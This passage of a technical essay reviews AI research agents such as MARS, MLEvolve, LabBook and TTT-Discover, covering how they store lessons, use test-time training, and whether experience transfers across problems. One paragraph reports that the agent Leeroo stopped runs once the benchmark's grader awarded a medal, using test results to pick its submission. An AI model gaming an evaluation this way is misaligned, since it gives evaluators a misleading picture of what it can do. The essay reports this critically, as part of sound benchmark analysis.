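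*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) varied the search rule and the operations for modifying programs together, and found that the combination matters. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), more advanced search rules brought only marginal benefits when the agent used AIDE's operations. So the changes the model proposes may limit these agents more than the choice of branch does.

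### Lessons that move between branches

A low mean score shows that a branch is doing badly but not why, so MARS also stores written lessons. After a solution has run, a language model reads the logs and notes what happened. In another call, the model compares the solution with the best earlier one and writes a lesson that gives the change that mattered, its effect, and a general rule for later attempts. Crashes produce separate debugging lessons, which explain the error and how to spot similar ones. The scaffold filters out lessons that repeat stored ones, puts the 30 most recent into later prompts, and tells the model to cite any it uses.

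In a competition on detecting cancer in tissue images, for example, MARS averaged the predictions of several networks and scored 0.976, while one of those networks scored 0.982 alone. According to the logs, this network had learned much faster than a weaker one, whose predictions lowered the combined score. The lesson was to avoid simple averages of models that differ a lot in quality.

All branches share the pool of lessons. Chen and colleagues report that 65.8% of solutions used earlier lessons, and that 63.0% of the lessons used came from a different branch. They take this as evidence that the agent generalises what it learns "across search paths". The figures do show that lessons pass between branches. But every branch works on the same competition, with the same data and scoring method, so the agent is still reusing experience within a single run. The fact that a solution cites a lesson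 also doesn't prove that the lesson helped.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the lessons were true. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reviewed all 3,611 solution lessons from one set of runs and judged that 88% correctly linked a change in score to a change in the code. The researchers inspected 20 by hand and agreed with 90% of those. A reviewer who reads code and logs can catch an invented explanation, but can't easily tell whether a small gain would appear in a second run. Chen and colleagues suggest that future systems repeat runs to make lessons more reliable.

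MLEvolve passes whole programs between branches. When a branch goes three attempts without improving, the model first reviews that branch's recent history. Later in the run, it may also see the best programs from other branches. On the bird recordings, one stuck branch adopted another's loss function, the formula that training minimises. If the whole search stalls for six steps, MLEvolve combines ideas from several branches into a new one.

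MLEvolve also has a written memory, which Du and colleagues call Retrospective Memory. One part is a fixed knowledge base that people prepared before any run, based on other people's experience with other problems. It lists suitable models for each type of task, with short advice drawn from open-source code and competition websites, and MLEvolve can consult it when writing its first drafts. The other part grows during the search and contains the agent's experience with the current problem. It records the plan, outcome and analysis of each program that runs. Once the model has sketched a plan, the scaffold looks up similar plans that worked or failed. After a crash, it looks up similar errors and how the agent fixed them.

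Du and colleagues tested each component's contribution by removing or replacing it on the 22 easiest competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite. The complete agent won medals in 18 of them. It won medals in 15 without Retrospective Memory, 15 with a standard tree search in place of its own, and 16 when it had to write code in one go instead of planning first and making small edits. Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026), in *Why Solve It Twice?*, treat differences of less than five percentage points on this subset as noise. Removing the memory lowered the medal rate by almost 14 points, so the memory probably helps.

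A smaller test on nine competitions separates the two parts of the memory. The complete agent won six medals and beat 82.4% of human competitors on average. Without the knowledge base, it won four medals and beat 76.1%. Without the growing memory, it also won four medals and beat 73.6%. Nine competitions are too few to rank the two parts, but the knowledge people prepared in advance seems to have mattered about as much as what the agent learned during the run. Removing the review of a branch's own recent history caused the largest loss, leaving the agent with three medals.

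Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on MARS. Removing the lessons caused what they call a "drastic" drop in performance on the 22 easiest competitions. Lessons helped more when they included a comparison to the best earlier solution. The gaps were larger on samples of harder competitions, presumably because those leave more room for mistakes.

### Results on MLE-bench

The medal rates below cover all 75 competitions. They come from Jiang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Du and colleagues.

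| Agent | Base model | Time per competition | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 hours | 23.1% |
| AIDE | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 hours | 32.4% |
| MARS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 hours | 43.1% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 hours | 56.0% |
| MARS+ (two trees at once) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 hours | 62.7% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 hours | 65.3% |

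The base model makes a large difference. AIDE's medal rate rose by about nine points when Chen and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the same scaffold and hardware. The scaffold made a larger difference in this comparison, with MARS beating AIDE by 20 points with the older model and by nearly 24 with the newer one. This lead can't be attributed to MARS's tree or lessons alone, because MARS also splits its code into modules, searches the web for suitable models before it starts, and analyses the data first.

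MARS also cost more, averaging $60.50 per competition for a 24-hour run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with $10.60 for AIDE. When Chen and colleagues limited MARS to four hours, its cost fell to $9.60 and its medal rate to 28.4%. At about the same cost, MARS led AIDE by about five percentage points instead of 20, although it ran for only a sixth of the time.

MLEvolve's lead over MARS is harder to interpret because the two systems used different base models and hardware. MLEvolve ran for half as long, but on an Nvidia H200, a much newer chip than MARS's A100, so it didn't necessarily use half as much computing.

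Du and colleagues also tried MLEvolve on 15 mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. They report that it got the best result on 11, compared with AlphaEvolve and several other systems, and call this "strong cross-domain generalization". Some margins are tiny. On one problem about placing points in a triangle, MLEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve first appears in the 16th decimal place. Like AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, these results are evidence that the method is general, but they don't show that working on Kaggle competitions made MLEvolve better at mathematics.

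### When the best validation score is luck

A validation score is an estimate, and an agent that picks the highest of many estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each one on 1,000 validation examples. Chance moves a typical score up or down by about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 83%, but its accuracy on the test set will still be around 80%. A program with a true accuracy of 81% would usually get a lower validation score than this one. In a real search tree, related programs make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of attempts.

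Luck can also affect where the search goes next. AIDE usually builds on the top scorer, so one lucky result can lead to many later attempts based on it. An average is less sensitive to a single lucky score. If one score in a branch with 12 visits is 0.06 too high, the branch's mean rises by only 0.005. MLEvolve loses some of this protection late in the run, when most steps start from the three programs with the best validation scores.

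According to *ScienceFlow*, Toledo and colleagues found a gap between validation and test results on MLE-bench that can misdirect the search. The medal tables for MARS and MLEvolve contain only test results, so they don't show how far off the agents' own estimates were. Gideoni and colleagues measured a drop of more than 10% on later mathematics questions, but this gives only a rough sense of scale.

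Some agents have defences against misleading scores. MARS keeps related records, such as several scans of one patient, on the same side of the split between training and validation data. MLEvolve has a language model check for information leaking between the two. The AI Scientist-v2 reruns the best experiment of each stage with different random numbers and reports the average, which reduces the effect of a lucky training run. Rerunning an experiment doesn't correct a flawed dataset, however. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code behind the accepted paper, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets.

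An agent can even use the test set to select its solution. Chen and colleagues, who list the set-ups of other agents on the public leaderboard, report that one of them, Leeroo, stopped a run early if the benchmark's grading code awarded it a medal. Its rates for valid submissions, above-median results and medals are all exactly 50.7%, as expected if it submitted only solutions that had already earned a medal. Its medal rate isn't comparable with that of an agent that has to choose a solution without seeing test results.

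### After the task ends

AIDE returns one script and begins the next task with an empty tree. The AI Scientist-v2 produces a paper and its code, and starts each new project from a new idea and a new root node. MARS returns a set of program files, and its published algorithm begins every competition by emptying the tree, the list of ideas it has tried, and both pools of lessons.

MLEvolve keeps its knowledge base from one task to the next, but people wrote it beforehand and the runs never add to it. Kim and colleagues classify the memory that MLEvolve builds up as it runs as belonging to a single task. They credit both MLEvolve and MARS with "partial" transfer of knowledge between tasks, which is generous to MARS because its lesson pools start empty.

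Losing the visit counts does not hurt these agents, since the counts would be useless in any other task. But a lesson such as MARS's warning against averaging strong models with weak ones would make sense in many other competitions, and a human competitor would probably remember it. Two agents, HASTE (built by Kim and colleagues) and ML-Master 2.0, do keep such lessons. ML-Master 2.0 worked through 407 other Kaggle competitions as a warm-up before its test on MLE-bench.

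## Learning during a run, in notes or in weights

FunSearch improves its programs during a run but leaves the model unchanged. Other systems also change how the model searches, either by having it write notes that guide its later proposals or by updating its weights through test-time training.

### A log and a notebook

MARS and MLEvolve add written lessons to a search tree. In *LabBook*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) use no tree, islands or other rule for picking a parent program. They argue that a scaffold that shows the model only a few selected programs hides most of what the run has found. If the scaffold never selects a failed attempt, the model can't see anything useful that attempt revealed. Putting the whole history in every prompt would make the prompts very long and repetitive.

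Their system, LabBook, keeps two records. One is a complete log of every program with its score and the evaluator's feedback. The other is a short set of notes in which the agent summarises what it has tried, which details mattered and what it learned. Each round has four steps:

1. The scaffold gives the agent the problem, the latest program with its feedback, the notes, and the best score so far.
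2. The agent can look things up in the log up to five times. It can ask for a list of all the scores, the code of any earlier program, or the full feedback on it.
3. The agent writes a complete new program and rewrites the notes.
4. The evaluator runs the program, and the scaffold adds the result to the log.

The notes stay short because the agent rewrites them each time instead of adding to them. After 50 rounds on a typical problem, they took up about 5 kilobytes, while the log had grown to more than 500.

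One test problem is to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, relative to the area the points span. In round 5, the agent tried a symmetrical arrangement, but the program crashed because it had nine limits for ten parameters. FunSearch would have discarded the program, but this agent wrote in its notes that the crash was a bug and that the idea was still untested. The repaired version raised the best score from 0.883 to 0.894.

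In round 33 the score reached 0.945, and the next 43 attempts failed to beat it. By round 50 the notes included a warning that extra search stages left too little time for the ones that worked. In round 77 the agent fetched the code from round 33, added two new search techniques and reached 0.947.

Yuan and colleagues tested LabBook on 49 problems drawn at random from Frontier-CS, a benchmark of open-ended programming problems scored from 0 to 100. They compared it with OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, and averaged three runs of each. LabBook finished 6.13 points ahead of AdaEvolve, the best of the others, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the base model, and 6.91 points ahead with Qwen 3.6 Flash.

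LabBook had also spent more by then, about $0.46 per problem with DeepSeek compared with AdaEvolve's $0.35. When both were limited to $0.35, LabBook's lead with DeepSeek was only about two points. Still, it seems more efficient, since it reached AdaEvolve's final score for 30% less money with DeepSeek and 49% less with Qwen. Some of the saving with DeepSeek comes from a large discount on repeated text, which applied to two-thirds of LabBook's tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). The Qwen provider gave no such discount.

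Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of LabBook with parts removed or replaced, giving each version 30 rounds with DeepSeek on nine other tasks. The scores below are averages, and a score of 1 means the version matched the best one on every task.

| Version | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete LabBook | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Log but no lasting notes | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Full history in every prompt | 0.949 | $0.315 |
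| Notes and the top-scoring program | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Notes but no log | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| Independent attempts | 0.873 | $0.118 |

The agent did nearly as well with the log alone as with both the log and the notes, and much worse with the notes alone. Access to exact code and results seems to have mattered more than a summary of them, at least in runs this short.

### Guidelines and strategies

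In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME), which separates advice about writing working programs from ideas for raising the score. They designed TTME as an addition to existing search systems, which keep their own rules for storing programs and choosing parents.

The practical advice goes into Guideline Memory. Every two steps of the search, the base model reads a summary of recent successes and failures and proposes up to three guidelines, each with a situation, an explanation and a specific action. For example, one guideline is to convert random numbers to the needed format after generating them, because the function that generates them crashes if the program specifies a format. If a new guideline closely resembles a stored one, the scaffold adds to the stored one's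 count. It deletes any guideline that hasn't come up again for more than 20 steps and keeps at most 24, all of which go into every prompt that asks for a program.

Strategy Memory starts from cases where a modified program scored higher than its parent. The model compares the two programs and describes the idea behind the change without naming any function or variable, so that the description also fits programs written differently. It then groups similar ideas into one entry, which explains how the idea works, how programs have used it and when each use is suitable. For example, one idea for a curve with several equally high peaks is to lower them all together, because lowering only one may leave the others just as high.

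The model picks a strategy that might help the current parent program and writes an instruction for applying it. It follows that instruction when writing half of the new candidates and writes the other half without one. Both memories start each run empty, as LabBook's notes do, whereas EvoMem keeps notes for later runs.

### Training for one excellent result

In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts, a program gives each a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a single problem during the search. Its method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts, updates the weights, and repeats this 50 times. A run with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, costs around $500.

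Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which is sensible for a model that people will use again and again. A discovery system needs only one excellent result, however poor its other attempts are. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

ln E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward of an attempt, E is the average over attempts from the same starting point, and β sets how strongly the best attempts count. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 5, while another earns 10 once in ten attempts and nothing otherwise. The steady model has an average of 5 and the erratic one an average of 1, so ordinary training would favour the steady model. With β at 1, the formula gives the steady model 5 and the erratic one about 7.7.

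As β grows, the formula depends more on the single best attempt. A large β makes training unstable early, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting point to limit how far one update can shift the model's behaviour.

TTT-Discover also stores earlier solutions and chooses which to build on, using a relative of the UCT rule from tree search. Each stored solution s gets the value

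Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Here Q(s) is the highest reward that any attempt starting from s has earned, and P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher. n(s) is the number of times the search has built on s or its descendants, T is the total for all solutions, and c sets how strongly the rule favours solutions it has explored less. UCT uses the mean reward instead of the maximum. If attempts from one program earn 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and attempts from another all earn 0.6, the second program has the higher mean, but the first has the higher Q because one of its attempts earned 0.9.

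Relying on the maximum score is safer in mathematics, where the evaluator can calculate a construction's score exactly, than in machine learning competitions, where validation scores are noisy.

TTT-Discover set new records on two mathematical problems and wrote code that would have won two past programming contests. It also beat the best human entry in a competition to write fast code for graphics chips, with a running time of 1,161 microseconds against 1,371 on one chip. For this task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested versions without some of the parts, using their own timing program:

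| What training favours | Builds on stored programs | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | Yes | 1,203 |
| Average result | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Best result | No | 5,274 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

Building on stored programs made the largest difference. Training achieved almost nothing when every attempt started from scratch, and little when it aimed at the average, but it cut the time by about 40% with stored programs and the new objective. These results come from only one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

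The trained weights are only a means of finding the solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that their goal is "not to generalize but to solve this specific problem". The run would count as a success even if the model became worse at everything else.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines training with an evolutionary search based on OpenEvolve. It stores up to 10,000 programs, and at each step it picks 32 and asks the model for 16 modified versions of each. It trains the model with a standard method that compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts. Unlike TTT-Discover, it doesn't put special emphasis on the best result.

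A working program's reward depends on its score. Responses that fail get a penalty:

- −0.4 if the response contains no edit in the required format
- −0.3 if the edit changes nothing or reproduces a program already in the database
- −0.2 if the program produces no solution, for instance because it crashes or runs out of time
- −0.1 if the solution breaks the rules of the problem, such as by letting circles overlap

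Wang, Su and colleagues tested two small models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights, on mathematical problems, most of them from the AlphaEvolve work. They made seven comparisons between training and keeping the weights fixed, with three runs of each. After the same number of steps, training gave better average and best scores in all seven.

The gain varied a lot. On packing 26 circles, training raised the small model's average from 2.03 to 2.35. The larger model was already so close to the record that training improved its average by only about 0.0006. ThetaEvolve also needed its database, because training that always started from the initial program did worse than searching the database with fixed weights.

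### Notes compared with weight updates

Liu and colleagues used TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve to compare learning through notes with learning through weight updates. They kept each system's search procedure and replaced its training with TTME.

One of their problems, Erdős's minimum overlap problem, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occurs as few times as possible. The score is that number of occurrences divided by n, for very large n. The table also includes the second autocorrelation inequality, which is about how a function overlaps with a reversed copy of itself. All the results are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using TTT-Discover's search.

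| What changes during the run | Erdős problem (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither notes nor weights | 0.380957 | 0.944771 |
| Weights | 0.380932 | 0.9472 |
| Notes | 0.380927 | 0.949248 |
| Both | 0.380944 | 0.944141 |

Notes scored better than weight updates on all five problems in the study. On the Erdős probl, their lead is 0.000005, or about a thousandth of one per cent of the score, and even the gap between notes and no learning is less than a hundredth of one per cent. Gaps this small are weak evidence that one way of learning is better than another, because a second run could easily change the order. Small gains can still matter in mathematics, since any improvement on a record is a new result.

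Liu and colleagues also took the scores for weight updates alone from the earlier TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve papers, and ran only the other versions themselves. This matters because runs with nominally the same set-up can differ by more than the effect of learning. On the second autocorrelation inequality, Wang, Su and colleagues reported a best score of 0.9433 from three ThetaEvolve runs without training, and 0.9469 with training. Liu and colleagues' single ThetaEvolve run without training or notes scored 0.9474, higher than the published result with training. Adding notes raised the score to 0.9481.

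The larger model's results on the Erdős problem show a similar pattern. With gpt-oss-120b and no learning, Liu and colleagues reached 0.380945 by building on stored solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reached 0.380906 with the same model and number of attempts, without building on earlier solutions. The gap between these two results is larger than any in the Erdős column above, and both used the simplest methods.

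The savings in computation are much clearer. On the three problems where Liu and colleagues measured them, TTME with Qwen3-8B used 82.8 to 84.6% less computation than weight updates and took 47.7 to 58.4% less running time, not counting the time to evaluate candidates. These figures include the extra model calls for writing and using notes. The comparison is therefore good evidence that notes can do about as well as weight updates on these problems with much less computation, but not that they find better solutions.

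Combining notes with weight updates did worse than notes alone on both problems in the table, and on one of them it did slightly worse than no learning. In the combined version, the model that writes the programs also writes the notes while its weights are changing, which may have made the notes worse. The differences are small, so they may also be due to chance.

### Trying the trained weights on other problems

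A person can read the notes from a run and see which lessons are about circles and which are about Python. Nobody can read changed weights this way, so the practical way to test what the trained model learned is to give it a new problem.

*ThetaEvolve* includes a small test of this kind. Wang, Su and colleagues took the 1.5-billion-weight model from their best run, after 150 steps of training on circle packing, and froze its weights. They then used it to start new searches on circle packing and on problems it hadn't trained on.

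On circle packing, the trained model improved its programs faster than the original model and reached a better score. On the new problems, its average results were much better than the original's, but its best results were only slightly better. It often matched or beat models trained directly on those problems. Wang, Su and colleagues conclude that the model may have learned to evolve programs in a way that transfers between tasks. They suggest training on several problems at once, as a method called Evolution Fine-Tuning does.

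This is evidence of cross-problem transfer, but the problems are closely related. Each requires a Python program that searches for a mathematical object with a high or low score, and all use the same scaffold and edit format. The test also used only one small model and one set of trained weights. The larger model had less to gain from training and might also gain less from transfer.

If training on circles helps with another problem as much as training on that problem does, the useful part of what the model learned is probably something all these problems require, rather than anything specific to circles. That could be judgment about which changes to try, or something much simpler.

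Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematical model on a single question over and over in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, a study with the same lead author as ThetaEvolve. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 questions, including that one, gave the same result.

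That question was fairly easy for the model even before training, as was another that worked well on its own, about the pressure of wind on a sail. On the sail question, the model usually reached the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048, and in 57.8% of samples it gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The official answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. When trained on either question, the model soon got it right almost every time, but its results on other questions kept improving for more than a thousand further steps. Training on a question from one area of mathematics often helped in others, and some single questions even improved results on a test outside mathematics.

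The training probably made the model use abilities it already had more reliably, since one easy question, especially one with an inaccurate answer, is unlikely to have taught it this much mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that for some questions most of the gain may come from correcting the format of the model's answers, and that format also explains a large part of the gain from the full set. They also found that training that rewarded only variety in the model's output, without checking whether answers were correct, improved the MATH500 result by 27.4%. Some questions, including the one about the sail, brought gains beyond better formatting.

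### Formatting, coding, persistence and judgment

ThetaEvolve's model could have improved on new problems by learning to format its edits more reliably. Suppose half of a model's edits fail because it misquotes the passage it is replacing, and training reduces these failures to one in ten. Every 100 responses then yield 90 usable edits instead of 50. The model's results will tend to improve on any problem with the same edit format, even if its ideas are no better.

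Wang, Su and colleagues checked for this by training the small model with a reward of 1 for any correctly formatted edit that produced a new program, whatever its score. On the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, the model averaged 1.678 with this reward, 1.677 without training and 1.641 with the normal reward. Formatting alone therefore doesn't explain the gain on that problem. But the model had trained on that problem, so the check doesn't directly explain the transfer from circle packing to other problems.

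The check also leaves out coding ability, because a program that crashed still earned the full reward if its edit was in the right format. A model that learns to avoid crashes, finish within the time limit and use numerical software correctly will do better on all of ThetaEvolve's problems. TTME's guideline about random numbers is a written lesson of this kind. It would be as useful for packing circles as for the Erdős problem, and it involves no judgment about either.

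Persistence could help as well. A model may stop reasoning too early, or it may return the program it was given with trivial changes, which ThetaEvolve discourages by penalizing repeated programs. In the experiment with one training question, the model's answers to that question became longer as training went on, and on other questions it used more words associated with checking its own work. Habits like these could improve results on many problems without making the model better at telling a promising idea from a poor one.

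Judgment would show more clearly in what a model does after a disappointing result. LabBook's agent showed a little of it when it recognised that a crash was not evidence against the symmetrical arrangement it was testing. ThetaEvolve's prompts leave less room for this because they contain a lot of strategic advice. The circle-packing prompt suggests placing larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges, and for three other problems GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 helped to write the suggestions. The comparison between the trained and untrained models is fair because both got the same advice, but a model could do better just by getting better at carrying it out.

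One way to separate these explanations is to compare how many programs work. Liu and colleagues found that both notes and weight updates increased the share of valid programs. On the Erdős problem, the two methods produced similar shares, but notes led to a slightly better best score. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of better ideas, though the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. A similar comparison would be useful for ThetaEvolve's trained model. If the trained model still beat the original on new problems when both had the same number of working, non-duplicate programs, better formatting and fewer crashes could not explain its advantage.

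## Why many attempts on one problem may teach little about the next

ThetaEvolve's small model did better on several mathematical problems after training only on circle packing. The training involved tens of thousands of attempts, but all at that one problem. A long run can measure very precisely how well a tactic works on one problem and still reveal little about how well it works on others, because the run samples only one problem. This applies whether the system stores the tactic in notes, weights or code.

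### Ten thousand attempts or fifty problems

Take a single tactic, such as starting each search from a symmetrical arrangement. Suppose a system can measure how much the tactic improves a score, on a scale that makes different problems comparable. Attempt i on problem j then gives a measured benefit of

μ + u_j + e_ij

Here μ is the tactic's average benefit across all the problems of interest. The part peculiar to problem j is u_j, which varies from problem to problem with standard deviation τ. The last part, e_ij, is noise in a single attempt, with standard deviation σ. If the system makes m attempts on each of n problems and averages the results, its estimate of μ has a variance of

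τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

The standard error, or typical size of the mistake, is the square root of this. Making more attempts on the same problems shrinks only the second term. The table shows some ways to divide 10,000 attempts when τ is 0.10 and σ is 0.30.

| Problems (n) | Attempts on each (m) | τ²/n | σ²/(nm) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000009 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.000009 | 0.045 |
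| 50 | 200 | 0.0002 | 0.000009 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 0.004 |

With one problem, almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing how typical that problem is. Stopping after 100 attempts instead of 10,000 would raise the standard error only from 0.100 to 0.104. One attempt on each of ten different problems would estimate the average benefit as precisely as 10,000 attempts on one.

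If the tactic gained 0.08 on the one problem, its average benefit could plausibly be from about −0.12 to 0.28. Even this range assumes a known τ, which a system can't estimate from a single problem.

A long run is still useful for the problem it is run on. Performance there depends on μ + u_j, which 10,000 attempts measure to within about 0.003. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. It scored 43.0 when it worked continuously, and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best. Experience with a task helped on that task, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would help on a different one.

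Selecting the best-performing tactic makes the difficulty worse. Suppose a system tries 20 tactics, each with an average benefit of zero across problems but an effect that varies between problems with a standard deviation τ of 0.10. The best of the 20 will typically gain about 0.19 on the current problem. A long run will correctly identify that tactic, but its expected benefit on the next problem is zero. Repeat tests on the same problem would not remove this gain, as they would a lucky validation score, because the tactic really does help there.

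Psychologists call a version of this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment Herbert Clark used to explain it in 1973. One experimenter tests people on a random selection of nouns and verbs and finds a difference between the two kinds of word. Another uses different nouns and verbs and finds a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction. Testing more people on the same words would make each experimenter more confident without bringing them closer to agreement.

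The effect is large in some tests of language models. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics question into a template and fills it with different names and numbers. When 100 questions came from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across random selections. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that, in the extreme case, a group of questions whose scores always agree counts as a single observation.

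### Knowing when a tactic applies

Even a system that knew μ exactly would not know what the tactic will do on the next problem, because that problem has its own peculiar part. The variance of a prediction for a new problem is

τ² + τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

In the same example, the typical error is 0.141 after one problem and 0.101 after fifty, and more experience cannot bring it below 0.10. If μ is 0.05 and the peculiar parts follow a bell curve, the tactic harms results on about 31% of new problems, so a lesson that is true on average can still cause negative transfer fairly often.

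Research judgment has to include some knowledge of when a tactic applies. For example, symmetrical starts may help mainly when the best solutions are symmetrical. If a feature like this explained three-quarters of the variance between problems, the remaining standard deviation would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. But a system can discover this only by comparing problems that have the feature with problems that lack it, so it can't learn this from a single problem.

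Making one attempt on each of 10,000 problems would rarely be sensible, even though the variance formula, taken literally, favours it. A tactic's benefit may appear only late in a long search, and people need time to prepare each problem. *How to distribute data across tasks for meta-learning?* (2021) analyses a related trade-off for models that learn from many small datasets. It finds that large budgets have a single best balance between the number of tasks and the data per task, and that hard tasks need more data each.

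### What the theorems prove

The theory of learning across tasks leads to a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about the form of the benefit. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) describes a learner whose tasks are drawn at random from a large collection of related tasks, called an *environment*. Before learning any one task, the learner has to choose a hypothesis space, which is the set of solutions it will consider. For recognising handwritten characters, a good choice might include only solutions that ignore small rotations. The learner sees m examples of each of n tasks and picks the hypothesis space that works best on them.

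Baxter proves that if a learner trains on enough tasks, with enough examples of each, then with high probability the hypothesis space it chooses will have an average error on new tasks at most ε above its average error on the training tasks. How many are enough depends on how many different hypothesis spaces the learner can choose from, but the theorem always requires at least 64/ε² tasks and 64/ε² examples of each. For an ε of 0.1, that means at least 6,400 tasks.

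These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee but not always necessary in practice. Baxter mentions an experiment in which a system learned to compare images from 400 Japanese characters and then successfully used the same comparison to learn 2,600 others. He also expects a learner with only one task will probably pick up a bias specific to that task. He points out that a good average doesn't rule out very bad results on some new tasks. If the average error is 0.05, up to a tenth of new tasks could have an error of 0.5 or more.

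Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty more clearly. Their learner carries a set of starting assumptions from task to task, in the form of probabilities for different solutions. With high probability, its expected error on a new task is at most

average error on the observed tasks + A/√n + B/√m

If tasks have different numbers of examples, m is a kind of average. A grows with how far the learner has moved from its original assumptions. B depends on that distance and on how far the learner's solution to each task departs from its current assumptions. Unlimited examples of a few tasks make the last term vanish but leave A/√n, while unlimited tasks with few examples of each leave only the last term.

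Both theorems require that past and future tasks come at random from the same environment. Discovery systems don't meet this requirement, because people choose the problems and each attempt depends on earlier ones. The theorems also give upper limits on error, so a learner could still do well after one task, but they show that the number of attempts on that task can't guarantee it.

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The proof assumes finite sets of candidates and possible scores, counts only evaluations of new candidates, and gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores to candidates.

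Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. A search tests A and gets a 1. Four of the eight problems fit this result. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C, so A's score doesn't help the search choose between B and C.

Wolpert and Macready therefore warn researchers to be very wary of generalising from results on a few sample problems. They also argue that the structure of real problems helps only if the search method matches it, and that somebody needs to know what that structure is to have grounds for choosing the method.

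Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem is weak evidence against transfer in discovery systems, because it would also rule out learning within a run. If every assignment of scores to candidate solutions were equally likely, stored scores would be useless on the next attempt as well as on the next problem. FunSearch and its successors improve during a run, so the scores in their problems can't be distributed that way. Wolpert and Macready say that practitioners never face such an even mix of problems.

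### When one problem might be enough

A critic could fairly ask what justifies the τ of 0.10 in the example above. Real problems share a lot of structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows that real datasets from many fields are highly compressible (a short description can reproduce them), while almost all data of the kind assumed by no-free-lunch theorems can't be compressed much. GPT models are biased toward simple patterns even before training, so one kind of model may suit many fields.

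If τ were 0.01 instead of 0.10, 10,000 attempts on one problem would give a standard error of about 0.010, which is smaller than the one for fifty problems in the table. Some groups of tasks do seem this similar. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. For a typical AI system, a task's project explained only about 3% of the variation in success, compared with about three-quarters for the mathematics templates. These percentages describe differences in difficulty, and tactics could still vary more between projects than difficulty does.

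τ also depends on the tactic. Checking that a program finishes before its time limit should help on nearly every problem with a time limit, while putting the largest circles in the middle helps on very few. A long run could teach the first kind of lesson well, although this would be coding competence more than research judgment.

The base model's existing knowledge provides another reply, and I think it is the strongest one in practice.

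The variance formula assumes the system has no prior knowledge. A model trained on a great deal of mathematics and code may already encode the fact that symmetrical starts suit symmetrical problems, and may need only a reminder or a missing detail. If this knowledge predicts most of the differences between problems, so that the unexplained part of τ is only 0.02, one long run can predict the benefit on a new problem to within about 0.03.

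Human experts learn quickly from single cases for much the same reason. A chemist can learn a lot from one surprising reaction because she has already seen many others. The small model that improved after training on a single mathematics question may be a similar case. But if transfer works this way, most of the judgment was in the model before the run, and ordinary advice might have brought it out just as well.

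A lesson can also generalise from one case if it comes with a correct causal explanation. For example, TTME's guideline about random numbers carries over because the function that caused the crash will behave the same way in any other problem. One crash is enough to learn this. The explanation also shows where the lesson stops applying, which an average benefit does not.

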